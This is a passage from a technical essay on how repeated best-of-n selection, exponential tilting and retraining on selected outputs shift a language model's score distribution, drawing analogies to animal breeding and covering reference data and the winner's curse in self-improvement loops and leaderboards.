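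The shrinking gains and the shrinking spread have the same cause. Far out in a normal distribution, at a score of x standard deviations above the mean, the probability of scoring higher drops by a factor of e for every additional 1/x of a standard deviation. That distance is about half a standard deviation at a score of 2 and about a fifth at a score of 5. The winners of a large draw therefore score just above a threshold, and the next round has little variation to select from. Each round of best-of-n raises a mean of m by approximately (log n)/m, so m² grows by a roughly constant amount per round and m grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

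This result depends on the original scores being normally distributed. If they had a tail that fell as exp(−x), each round of best-of-4 would eventually add log 4, or 1.39, because such a tail has the same shape wherever it is cut. If they had a hard maximum, the gains would shrink faster than with a normal distribution. Only the formula F^(nᵏ), the win rate and the KL divergence are the same in every case, so a developer can't predict the gain in score from n and k alone.

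### Exponential tilting

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while *exponential tilting* also uses their size. Tilting multiplies the probability of each output by exp(βr), where r is its score and β is a positive constant, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. No other reweighting achieves a higher expected score at the same KL divergence from the starting distribution. Tilting is also the exact optimum of a common training objective for language models, which rewards a high average score and penalises KL divergence.

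On a standard normal distribution, completing the square gives the result:

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\beta x} = e^{\beta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\beta)^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is a normal curve centred on β, multiplied by a constant that the rescaling removes. Tilting therefore moves the mean by β and leaves the variance at 1. The KL divergence is the average of βx − β²/2 over the new distribution. This average equals β²/2, or half the squared shift.

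Each tilt moves the mean by the same amount. Ten tilts with β = 1.03 multiply into one tilt with β = 10.3, so the mean rises to 10.3, exactly as it would in a breeding population that regained its full spread every generation. The KL divergence from the original distribution grows faster, from 0.53 nats after one tilt to about 53 after ten, which is four times the divergence after ten rounds of best-of-4.

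Tilting keeps the variance constant because its multiplier has no upper limit. With β = 1.03, tilting makes an output that scores 5 about 100 times as likely, while best-of-4 makes it at most four times as likely. However, repeated tilting is hard to carry out by sampling. Ten tilts would make scores around 10.3 typical, but only about 4 in every 10²⁵ draws from the original distribution score above 10.3, so nobody could collect them.

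At the same KL divergence, tilting and repeated best-of-n give fairly similar means. At 12.9 nats, tilting moves the mean by 5.1 standard deviations, and ten rounds of best-of-4 move it by 4.9. But the tilted scores have a standard deviation of 1, while the selected scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved in total, but it doesn't determine how much variety remains.

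### When best-of-n is close to a tilt

Best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but of a different quantity, the logarithm of the quantile U. Its multiplier nUⁿ⁻¹ equals n exp((n − 1) log U), so β = n − 1. Sessa and colleagues point out that log U mostly penalises bad outputs and gives little extra credit to excellent ones. Going from the 10th percentile to the median raises log U by 1.61, while going from the 99th percentile to the best output in a million raises it by only 0.01.

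*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for a single draw with continuous scores, the two distributions of the scores themselves coincide if and only if there is a highest possible score and the distances below it follow an exponential distribution whose rate matches n and β. In that case, log U increases linearly with the score. Normally distributed scores don't satisfy this condition for any n above 1.

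They also prove a weaker kind of agreement for long outputs whose score is a sum of local terms. If n grows exponentially with the length of the output, the KL divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions, divided by that length, goes to zero. Earlier work had shown this for outputs with independent fragments, and they extend it to cases where each fragment depends on the ones just before it. In the normal example, ten rounds of best-of-4 and the tilt with the same KL divergence from the original distribution are still about 1 nat apart, with very different spreads. But that gap is only 8% of the 12.9 nats that each has moved, compared with 18% after one round.

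Whether best-of-n is close to optimal also depends on the metric. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, find that the reweighting with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is an exponential tilt by the quantile U. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point lower at n = 2, and the gap is even smaller at larger n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, for selection with an imperfect score, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor among methods that can only sample outputs and score them, but not for expected reward. Win rate is already near its maximum of 100% after a few rounds, so it barely distinguishes a mean of 3 from a mean of 5.

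### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to approximate the tilted distribution by sampling. The procedure draws n outputs and selects output i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which leaves the original distribution unchanged. For any fixed λ, increasing n moves the resulting distribution towards the exponential tilt with β = 1/λ.

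The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More exactly, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{C^2}{n}\right)$$

where C is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) divided by its mean. For standard normal scores, C² is exp(1/λ²) − 1. A tilt of one standard deviation has C² = 1.7, so 100 draws bring the gap below 0.02 nats. A tilt of 4.87 standard deviations has C² of about 2 × 10¹⁰, and the guarantee then requires tens of billions of draws.

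With few draws, soft best-of-n can't get close to a strong tilt at any temperature. It chooses one of n outputs, so it can make any output at most n times as likely, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is at most log n. For n = 4 that maximum is 1.39 nats, but a tilt of two standard deviations has a divergence of 2 nats. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) calculates the finite-n divergence and its limit as n grows for several reward profiles, and the limit can be substantially larger.

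The temperature is useful for smaller moves away from the original model's distribution. In an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, a model has three outputs with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and the rarest has by far the highest score. Until n reaches about 50, ordinary best-of-n achieves a lower score than tilting would at the same KL divergence. Soft best-of-n stays close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence throughout, if the temperature isn't too low for the number of draws.

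### What reweighting can reach

None of these methods can produce an output outside the original distribution's support. Wherever F is 0, Fⁿ is also 0, and multiplying a probability of zero by exp(βr) still gives zero. The program with ten stored sentences would end up repeating its highest-scoring one.

Repeated selection from a fixed model can move a distribution past its original sample range. Reweighting can make an output common if it had nonzero probability, even if it was too rare to appear in any practical sample. Scores above 5 rise from about 3 in 10 million at the start to 26% of the selected outputs after ten rounds.

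Repeated best-of-n from a fixed model can keep raising the score only while each round has fresh draws. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 outputs and runs every round on this pool. No round can exceed the pool's highest score, which averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If each round samples from the pool with replacement, the top output makes up about 64% of the selected outputs after five rounds of best-of-4 and 98% after six, so the seventh round has almost nothing left to choose between. Over many such pools, the final result after ten rounds is equivalent to best-of-1,000, whereas ten rounds with fresh draws would be equivalent to best-of-1,048,576.

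*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) states the corresponding limit on KL divergence. Selection from a pool of m equally weighted outputs can't move further from that pool's own distribution than

$$\log\frac{m}{n_{\text{top}}}$$

where n_top is the number of outputs that tie for the highest score. A pool of 1,000 with a single winner allows 6.9 nats. If the rater gives whole marks out of ten and 50 of the outputs receive a ten, the limit is log 20, or 3.0 nats. Selection stops when every survivor has a ten, even though some of the 50 answers may be much better than others, because the score can't tell them apart.

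Best-of-n normally compares answers to the same prompt. If the developer instead pools answers to different prompts and keeps the top quarter, easy prompts will supply more than their share of the survivors. Part of the rise in average score then comes from the changed mix of prompts, not from better answers to any given prompt. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* shows that tilting the whole pool gives the same result as tilting each prompt separately only when the rescaling constant is the same for every prompt.

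### Selecting parts instead of whole outputs

So far each selection has kept or discarded a whole output. A draft with a strong first half and a weak second half therefore has only an average chance of surviving. If the developer can choose the best version of each part separately, the same number of drafts yields a much higher-scoring output.

Suppose an output's score is the sum of the scores of its 16 independent segments. Each segment's score has a variance of 1/16, and so a standard deviation of 1/4, which gives the total a standard deviation of 1. The developer generates four versions of every segment and keeps the best of each. Each segment gains 1.03 of its own standard deviations, which adds 0.257 to the total, so the 16 segments together add 4.1. Best-of-4 on whole outputs takes the same amount of generation but gains only 1.03.

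Selecting each of m equal segments separately gives √m times the gain of selecting whole outputs, because the developer adds up m gains and each segment's standard deviation is 1/√m of the total's. Reaching 4.1 standard deviations by selecting whole outputs would take about 30,000 drafts. The gap is larger for longer outputs. With 32 segments, four drafts of each give a gain of 5.8 standard deviations, which would take about 200 million whole drafts to match. Good and bad segments tend to cancel out in a long output, so a draft in which nearly every segment is good is extremely rare.

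*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a similar case in which each segment is either right or wrong. If a segment is right with probability μ, the best of n versions is right with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. With 16 segments that are each right half of the time, choosing the best of four versions of each segment gives 15 right on average, while choosing the best of four whole drafts gives about 10.

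Unequal segments reduce the gain, but often only moderately. If one segment accounts for half of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, best-of-4 on each segment gains 3.5 standard deviations instead of 4.1. tsvibt applies the same calculation to a hypothetical procedure that assembles a set of human chromosomes from the best available version of each. If all 23 chromosomes were equally important, the gain would be √23 (about 4.8) times the gain from choosing among complete sets. Human chromosomes vary in length by a factor of about five, so the real factor would be somewhat lower.

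Segment selection gets close to the ideal distribution with far fewer drafts than selection on whole outputs. The ideal distribution is the same in both cases. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so tilting every segment by its own score has exactly the same effect as tilting the whole output by the total score. Segment selection doesn't reduce KL divergence. Best-of-4 on each of 16 segments has a divergence of 16 × 0.64, or 10.2 nats, slightly more than the 9.3 nats of best-of-30,000 on whole outputs.

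Selecting segment by segment requires a score for each segment. A single mark for a finished essay doesn't show which paragraph earned it. Some automatic raters score each step of a mathematical solution, but running them at every step can take a lot of compute. The example above needs 64 segment scores, while whole-output selection needs four scores. A segment's value also must not depend much on the other segments. A paragraph taken from one draft may use a term that only another draft defines. Generating each segment as a continuation of those already chosen avoids this problem, but the best-scoring opening can still lead to a worse ending.

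Choosing block by block reduces the required n much less on real text than in the idealised example with 16 independent segments, where n could be more than 7,000 times smaller. Beirami and colleagues cite work by Mudgal and colleagues in which this method generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

Selecting segments resembles recombination because it can combine good parts from different drafts. Four versions of each of 16 segments can form about 4.3 billion different outputs, and the developer finds the best one without generating the rest. Mating combines genes at random, and the breeder selects among whole offspring without knowing which genes made them good. Choosing each segment by its score is therefore more effective than mating in a single round.

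However, it does not restore variation. If the developer repeats the process with the same fixed model, each segment follows the F^(nᵏ) rule that whole outputs followed before. The gain falls from 4.1 standard deviations in the first round to 2.9 in the second and 1.1 in the tenth. By the tenth round, each segment in a finished output is the best of 1,048,576 versions.

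## Retraining on selected outputs

Fine-tuning a model on its selected outputs changes the distribution that the next round samples from. The effects of selection therefore carry over from one round to the next, which does not happen with best-of-n. Whether fine-tuning also introduces new variation depends on how it turns the selected outputs into a new distribution.

### One round of the loop

The model writes several candidates for each prompt, a rater scores them, and the developer keeps the best. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the kept outputs more likely, and the adjusted model writes the candidates for the next round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of image generators already do much of this selection. Midjourney, for example, shows four pictures for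 each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged pictures, and developers can train later models on it. This is close to best-of-4 selection with the users' taste as the score.

If training reproduced the distribution of the kept outputs perfectly, ten rounds of best-of-4 selection would give the same result as one best-of-1,048,576 selection from the original model. Retraining would still require far less sampling, because the weights store the progress of earlier rounds and each round needs only four draws per training example. But networks don't reproduce the distribution perfectly, and the differences can move the model's outputs further than exact reweighting would, or stop them from moving sooner.

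### How training changes outputs that nobody sampled

Let θ stand for the model's weights and p(y) for the probability of output y. Fine-tuning on kept outputs y₁ to yₘ raises the sum of their log-probabilities. One small training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta \log p(y_i)$$

The gradient ∇ lists how much each weight affects the log-probability. The same weights also determine the probability of every other output. To first order, which means for small steps, the log-probability of any output y changes by

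$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(y_i)$$

Each term is an inner product, which is positive when the weight changes that raise the probability of yᵢ also raise the probability of y. Output y can therefore become more likely even if it was never among the candidates.

Suppose a model solves arithmetic problems, and 10% of its answers show the working and 10% check the result. The two habits are independent, so 1% of answers do both. A developer retrains the model on two answers, one that only shows its working and one that only checks its result. Each habit has its own weight, equal to the habit's log-odds. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to that weight is 0.9 if the answer has the habit and −0.1 if it doesn't. An answer with both habits therefore has the gradient (0.9, 0.9), and the kept answers have (0.9,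 −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). The inner product of the first gradient with each of the other two is 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step on the two kept answers raises the log-probability of doing both by about 0.5 × (0.72 + 0.72) = 0.72, so the probability roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%.

If training continued until the model fit the two kept answers as well as it could, each habit would appear in 50% of answers, and 25% would have both. A model that stored a separate probability for every complete answer would instead split all its probability between the two kept answers. Shared parameters can give probability to a combination missing from the kept set, which exact reweighting can't do. Mating similarly brings together favourable traits from different parents.

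The formula doesn't include the score of y, so this training step would make answers with both habits more likely even if they ran over a length limit and scored badly. Shared parameters can therefore produce new outputs that score worse than the selected ones used for training, as well as outputs that score better, and the next round of selection has to filter out the worse ones.

### Four results from the same selection rule

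In the running example, best-of-4 selection always raises the mean by 1.03 standard deviations in the first round. The gains in the next nine rounds depend on how retraining turns the kept scores into a new distribution.

One possibility is to fit a new normal distribution to the mean and variance of the kept scores. The cross-entropy method, a planning algorithm that Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe, works this way. It samples action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps those with the highest returns and refits the distribution to them. Each round of best-of-4 multiplies the standard deviation by 0.70, so the gains form a geometric series:

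$$1.03\,(1 + 0.70 + 0.70^2 + \dots) = \frac{1.03}{1 - 0.70} \approx 3.4$$

The mean reaches 3.35 after ten rounds and would gain only another 0.1 if selection continued forever. Exact reweighting raises the mean to 4.9 because it preserves the shape of the upper tail. After one round, exact reweighting makes a score above 5 about four times as likely as at the start, while the refitted normal distribution, which is narrower and symmetric, makes it about 38 times less likely.

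Selection can also move the mean while the spread stays the same. Dai and Du describe a related planner, model predictive path integral control, which draws action sequences around its current plan and moves the plan to their weighted average. If the spread stays at 1, each round of best-of-4 raises the mean by 1.03, and ten rounds raise it by 10.3. Selection removes 0.51 of variance each round, so something has to restore it.

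| How the next round gets its variation | Mean after ten rounds | Standard deviation after ten rounds | Gain in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit mean and variance | 3.35 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Exact reweighting | 4.87 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Breeding, with many genes | 8.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Refit mean, hold spread fixed | 10.3 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Every row uses the same selection rule, but the final means differ by a factor of three because the procedures restore variation in different ways.

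A model's structure can restore the spread of scores without anyone setting it. Suppose an output has 100 parts, each right half the time, and its score is the number of right parts. The initial scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the founders in the breeding example with 100 genes. A model that stores one probability per part and treats the parts as independent learns only how often each part is right in the selected outputs. After the first round, each part is right about 55% of the time, so the standard deviation is still 4.97. Repeating this ten times raises the mean to about 93. Mating raised it to 89 in the breeding example, and exact reweighting would raise it only to 73 or 74, the score of the best in a million original outputs.

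Unlike real text, this toy model has a score that is a plain sum, parts that don't affect one another, and enough winners to estimate every probability accurately. A language model has to learn that a sentence depends on the one before it, so it can't reshuffle parts as freely. Its behaviour could fall anywhere between the rows of the table, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the spread will recover.

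### Iterated distillation in practice

One form of *distillation* trains a model to imitate the best of n outputs, so that users need to generate only one output. Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, generates candidates from a saved copy of the model, called the anchor, and trains the model to match the anchor's best-of-n distribution. The current model then replaces the anchor, and the process repeats.

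They tested this on summaries of news articles, replacing the anchor every 1,000 training steps. With a fixed anchor and an n of 4, 8 or 16, the reward stopped rising, sooner for smaller n. With a moving anchor and an n of only 2 or 4, it rose throughout the experiment. Moving the anchor let the model get further from the original and reach a higher reward, but over the range they tested, the two versions had nearly the same reward quantile at any given KL divergence from the original model. Exact reweighting would give the same result.

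The measure of fit also affects how much variety survives. Fine-tuning on the winners minimises the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the model. This penalises the model for missing any kind of output that wins, so its distribution can become too broad. Minimising the reverse divergence penalises the model for producing outputs that rarely win, which can make it collapse onto a few outputs that win often. Sessa and colleagues weighted the two divergences equally. In their test with n = 8, this achieved reward quantiles similar to those from minimising the reverse divergence alone, while fine-tuning on the winners achieved lower ones.

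The version used for larger models needs less compute. It draws two samples per prompt from the anchor, which moves slightly at every step as a running average of the weights. On Google's Gemma 7B, this version reached the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, at a much lower KL divergence. Google used the method to train Gemma 1.1, so iterated distillation works outside small experiments.

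### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove what happens when training fits the selected outputs exactly. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. This is soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1. They assume that scores have an upper limit r*, and that the starting model has some chance of producing scores arbitrarily close to it. Each round then raises the average of exp(r) by at least

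$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of exp(r), so a population with more varied scores improves faster. This follows from the Price equation. When K is very large, an output's relative fitness is exp(r) divided by the population average of exp(r), so the covariance between fitness and exp(r) is the variance of exp(r) divided by that average. If the retrained model fits the selected outputs perfectly, the transmission term is zero, and selection accounts for the whole change in average exp(r).

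As the loop repeats, this variance goes to zero and the average of exp(r) approaches its maximum. If the starting model also has a positive probability of producing the top score, the distribution converges to the original one restricted to top-scoring outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The loop therefore ends at the highest score the starting model could produce, which may be higher than any score in the first sample.

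The result depends on the upper limit on scores. A normal distribution has no such limit, and with very large K each round of this loop is an exponential tilt, which raises the mean without shrinking the variance. The theorem also assumes perfect fitting, which excludes the effects of shared parameters, so we can't use it to determine how far retraining moves a real network's outputs.

Their experiment with a real network agrees with the theorem as far as it tests it. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored each generated image by a classifier's confidence that it showed an aeroplane. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. Over ten rounds the average score rose steadily and the output collapsed to aeroplanes. The experiment shows convergence but doesn't test movement beyond the starting range, because about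 a tenth of the original images were already aeroplanes.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) find a similar end point for iterated best-of-n by treating it as a game between two copies of a model. They assume that the starting model gives every possible answer some probability. Without any correction towards that model, the loop converges to a distribution that no other can beat more than half of the time, counting ties as half a win. Only a distribution made up entirely of top-scoring answers has this property.

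### Mixing in reference data

Developers can slow the collapse by adding *reference data*, either real data or outputs from the original model, to each round's training set. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) still stays above its starting value. If selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays below a fixed limit, however long the loop runs.

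The running example shows why this threshold exists. Best-of-4 can make the highest scores up to four times as likely among the selected outputs. If selected outputs are a fifth of the data, they contribute at most 4/5 of the top scores' previous probability, and the reference data adds a constant amount each round. The total therefore converges, no score becomes more than four times as likely as it was at the start, and the mean stops at about 0.29.

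If half of the training data is selected outputs and half is reference data, the probability of the top scores roughly doubles each round. After ten rounds, about 0.04% of outputs score above 5, compared with 26% without reference data. If the loop continued indefinitely, the scores of 46% of outputs would keep rising, while the rest would stay in a fixed distribution. Reference data maintains variety, but most of what it adds comes from the original range. Unlike mating, it doesn't recentre the variation around the latest winners.

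Yang and colleagues study a different kind of mixing, which multiplies powers of the distributions instead of pooling their samples. In the running example, with weights of 0.8 on the original distribution and 0.2 on the best-of-4 distribution, the loop settles at ordinary best-of-4, which has a mean of 1.03.

Retraining can reduce diversity even without any selection. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small language models over 20 generations on a growing pool of human and generated posts. On one collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when generated posts made up a sixteenth of each addition to the pool. The losses grew with that share and levelled off once it reached about half. Losses were also clear on one collection of Reddit posts, but small on another and on a collection of senators' tweets. This loss of diversity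 resembles drift in a small breeding population, although each generation started from a fresh base model and inherited only the data.

Users may also select outputs by different scores. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add malicious users who choose by a different score from genuine users. If the exponentials of the two scores have a positive covariance, the average of exp(r) for genuine users still rises. If the covariance is negative, this average is no longer guaranteed to rise, even with real data added.

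The score can still rise without the guarantee. Suppose a fifth of the users in the running example pick the worst of every four outputs. The mean still rises by 0.62 in the first round, and the variance grows from 1 to 1.17 because some users favour high-scoring outputs and others favour low-scoring ones.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes shift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, any type of output with a large enough early advantage can take over, because its popularity also changes the score. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes in the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats made cats take over. When 90% of the training data consisted of real images, the classes stayed nearly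 equally common with either initial preference.

They also prove that, with enough reference data, retraining reaches the same end point from any start, but this theorem doesn't cover their experiment. At the experiment's setting for how strictly users follow their preferences, the theorem allows fewer than one selected image in ten billion, while the experiment used one in ten. They acknowledge that the constants describe the worst case, and the experiment suggests that far less reference data is enough, at least for ten classes and 20 rounds.

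The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four animal and vehicle classes above 8% of the output. All four fell below 8% when the reference data had equal numbers of every class and selected images made up half of the training set. When the reference data was weighted towards the classes at risk, all four stayed above 8%, even though selected images made up two thirds of the training set.

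### Measuring the response in language models

In a five-week project published in July 2026 without peer review, one researcher tested a version of the breeder's equation on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, two open language models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. The researcher first fine-tuned each model to have a tendency towards either risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The researcher then used separate prompts to measure the tendency on a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, this was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option.

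The simplest prediction was that the model's next value would equal the average of the kept answers, which assumes a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Training therefore passed on much of the selected difference, but the prediction was only modestly better than assuming no change.

The researcher also predicted the selection differential before the judge made its choices. The prediction was the spread of the candidates' values multiplied by the correlation between those values and the judge's preferences. Over 367 rounds, it explained 80% of the variance in the actual differentials. The breeder's equation also includes the selection intensity i, but leaving it out changes little because i is 0.95 for the top two of six normally distributed candidates.

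Measurements from the first round also predicted the final values of whole runs, with an average error of 0.118, against 0.431 for predicting no change. Values moved most in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The predictions were wrong mainly because the judge's correlation with the value changed as the candidates changed. When the forecast added random noise at each step, 89% of the final values fell inside bands meant to contain 80%, so the bands were slightly too wide.

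In one run, the candidates had become nearly identical. Adding answers from the original model restored their spread, and selection started to move the value again. In another run, the value had climbed near the top of the scale, and replacing the judge with one that always preferred the safer option reversed the climb. Each result comes from a single experiment.

A gambling answer either takes the risk or doesn't, so the first set of candidates can already contain both extremes, and the project can't test movement past the original range. The standard deviation of the answers is also largest, at 0.5, when half are risky, and falls to 0.22 when 95% are. Some levelling off would therefore happen no matter how well training preserved other kinds of variety. The project supports the breeder's equation as a short-term forecast for small models, but it doesn't show that retraining can keep producing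 higher scores than any seen at the start.

### Ways to supply new variation

Raising the *sampling temperature* makes unlikely fragments of text more common. In the arithmetic example, a temperature of 2 raises each habit from 10% to 25% and the combination from 1% to 6.25%, without any training. But errors also become more common. Suppose an answer requires 100 choices, each between a right fragment and a wrong one, and the model picks the right one 99% of the time at the normal temperature. Then 37% of answers are fully correct. At a temperature of 2, the model picks the right fragment 91% of the time, and only about 7 answers in 100,000 are fully correct.

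Temperature adjusts the probabilities of one fragment at a time rather than those of complete answers. Dai and Du give an example in which one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Halving the temperature squares the openings' probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which favours the second opening by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers favours the first, by 0.16 to 0.12. Lowering the temperature to get the model's most probable answers may therefore favour an opening that doesn't lead to the most probable one.

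New prompts supply different material and can reveal abilities that the old prompts never required. The improvement may carry over to other tasks because they share weights, but how far is uncertain. Kovač and colleagues found that text from one internet domain had little influence on what their models generated for another. If the same is true of selected outputs, adding cooking questions may do little to restore variety in a model's proofs.

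Developers can also put earlier high-scoring answers in the context, the text the model reads before it writes. The model then generates new candidates around those answers, while its weights and randomness stay the same. If the new candidates resemble the examples and vary as much as before, this comes close to moving the mean while holding the spread fixed. If shown two good answers with different strengths, the model might combine them, but it might also copy them, which would reduce the spread.

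### Testing whether retraining goes further than selection

A direct test would measure how many samples from the original model it takes for the best one to match the retrained model's average score, using the same prompts and rater for both models. Ten rounds of best-of-4 by exact reweighting can match at most the best of 4^10, or 1,048,576, original samples. If the retrained model scores higher than that, something besides selection from the original distribution must have contributed, such as shared parameters or new data.

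Small samples can't show whether retraining has moved a model past its original range. Sessa and colleagues estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt during training and used 32 for evaluation. After three rounds of perfect best-of-4 selection, a typical output beats all 32. The original model's best score may also keep rising as more samples are drawn, well past 32. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. A retrained model can therefore score far above the original model's best of 32 samples but below its best of a million.

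The second measurement is the probability of each retrained output under the original model. Ten rounds of exact best-of-4 can't make any output more than 4¹⁰ times as likely, so its log-probability can rise by at most 13.9 nats. A larger rise proves that training did more than reweight, but the output may be no better, because small changes in style add up over a long text. In an answer of 300 fragments, an average rise of 0.05 nats per fragment adds up to 15 nats, which exceeds the limit.

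Combining scores and probabilities avoids having to draw millions of samples for every prompt. The developer draws outputs from the retrained model and weights each by its original probability divided by its new one. The original model's chance of scoring at least s is then

$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{score} \ge s) = \mathrm{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{score}(y)\ge s\}\right]$$

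where the last factor is 1 for outputs that score at least s and 0 for the rest. The estimate is unreliable if a few outputs carry most of the weight, and it will usually be too low if the retrained model has nearly stopped producing some kinds of good answer. Direct sampling from the original model can check it at moderate scores, where good answers are still common enough to find. If the two methods agree there, the weighted estimate becomes more credible at scores that no affordable sample would reach.

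## Selecting checkpoints, prompts and agents

A team that ends training with 20 saved checkpoints usually tests them all and releases the best. Selection happens only once, because the team doesn't train new models from the winner. A prompt optimizer rewrites the winning prompt, tests the new versions and selects again. Only the optimizer can keep raising its score from round to round, even if both use the same test and selection rule.

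### One choice among finished models

If m checkpoints are independent draws from what the training process could have produced, keeping the best one is best-of-n with n = m. The KL divergence of the selected checkpoint's distribution from that of a single draw is at most log m − (m − 1)/m, or 2.05 nats for 20 checkpoints and 2.93 for 50. With normally distributed scores, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 50 averages 2.25. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, so a standard deviation may be only a point or two on the test. The bound covers only the choice among checkpoints, and training may have moved all of them far from the original model.

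As with any fixed pool, a second round on the same 20 checkpoints would return the same winner, and a longer test could at most find a better one among them. Further gains require altered versions of the winner that inherit some of what made it win. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) likewise assumes heredity, variation and selection when arguing that competition between models improves their predictions.

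### The winner's curse

On a 16-question test, each answer is worth 6.25 percentage points, and a different 16 questions could easily produce a different winner. Chance in which questions are used affects selection as soil and weather do in maize, so heritability can be well below 1 even when the developer copies the winner perfectly.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this to systems that propose changes to themselves, score the changes on a small test and keep the best one if it beats the current version. The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the top-scoring candidate to be worse than its score indicates. A short calculation gives the average size of this gap.

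Suppose the true effects of K candidates are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Each measured effect also contains two errors. One is common to all the candidates, because they are all compared with the same current version on the same questions, and it can't change their ranking. The other is each candidate's own luck, with standard deviation e. Apart from the common error, measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the winner leads the average candidate by κ times that amount, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. As in the breeder's equation, only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. The rest is the overstatement:

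$$\kappa\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

The common error averages zero on fresh questions, so it adds nothing to this.

In one of Hu and Tang's settings, the true effects of a model's rewrites of its own instructions had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Suppose four such candidates are each tested on 16 questions, and luck has a variance of 0.08 per question, which is within the range they observed. The standard deviation due to luck is then √(0.08/16) = 0.071, also 7.1 points. Half of the variance in measured effects is therefore real, and their standard deviation is 10 points. With κ = 1.03, the winner leads the average candidate by 10.3 points on the test but by only 5.2 in reality, so the winner's curse is 5.1 points. A test with 256 questions would reduce it to about 0.4.

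The curse gets worse if the system accepts a candidate only when it appears to beat the current version. Suppose a candidate is truly worse than the current version by e points, and the luck in its score has a standard deviation of e. The system accepts it only if its luck exceeds e, and Hu and Tang calculate that its luck then averages 1.53e. If e is 7.1 points, the system records an average gain of 3.7 points when it accepts this candidate, but true performance falls by 7.1 points.

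### Choosing the best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had been testing several private versions of a model there and publishing the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

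Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. They report that choosing the best of 20 gained about 50 points, but elsewhere in the paper they report a gain of about 100 points for the best of 10. They also ran a small test on the real leaderboard, where two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

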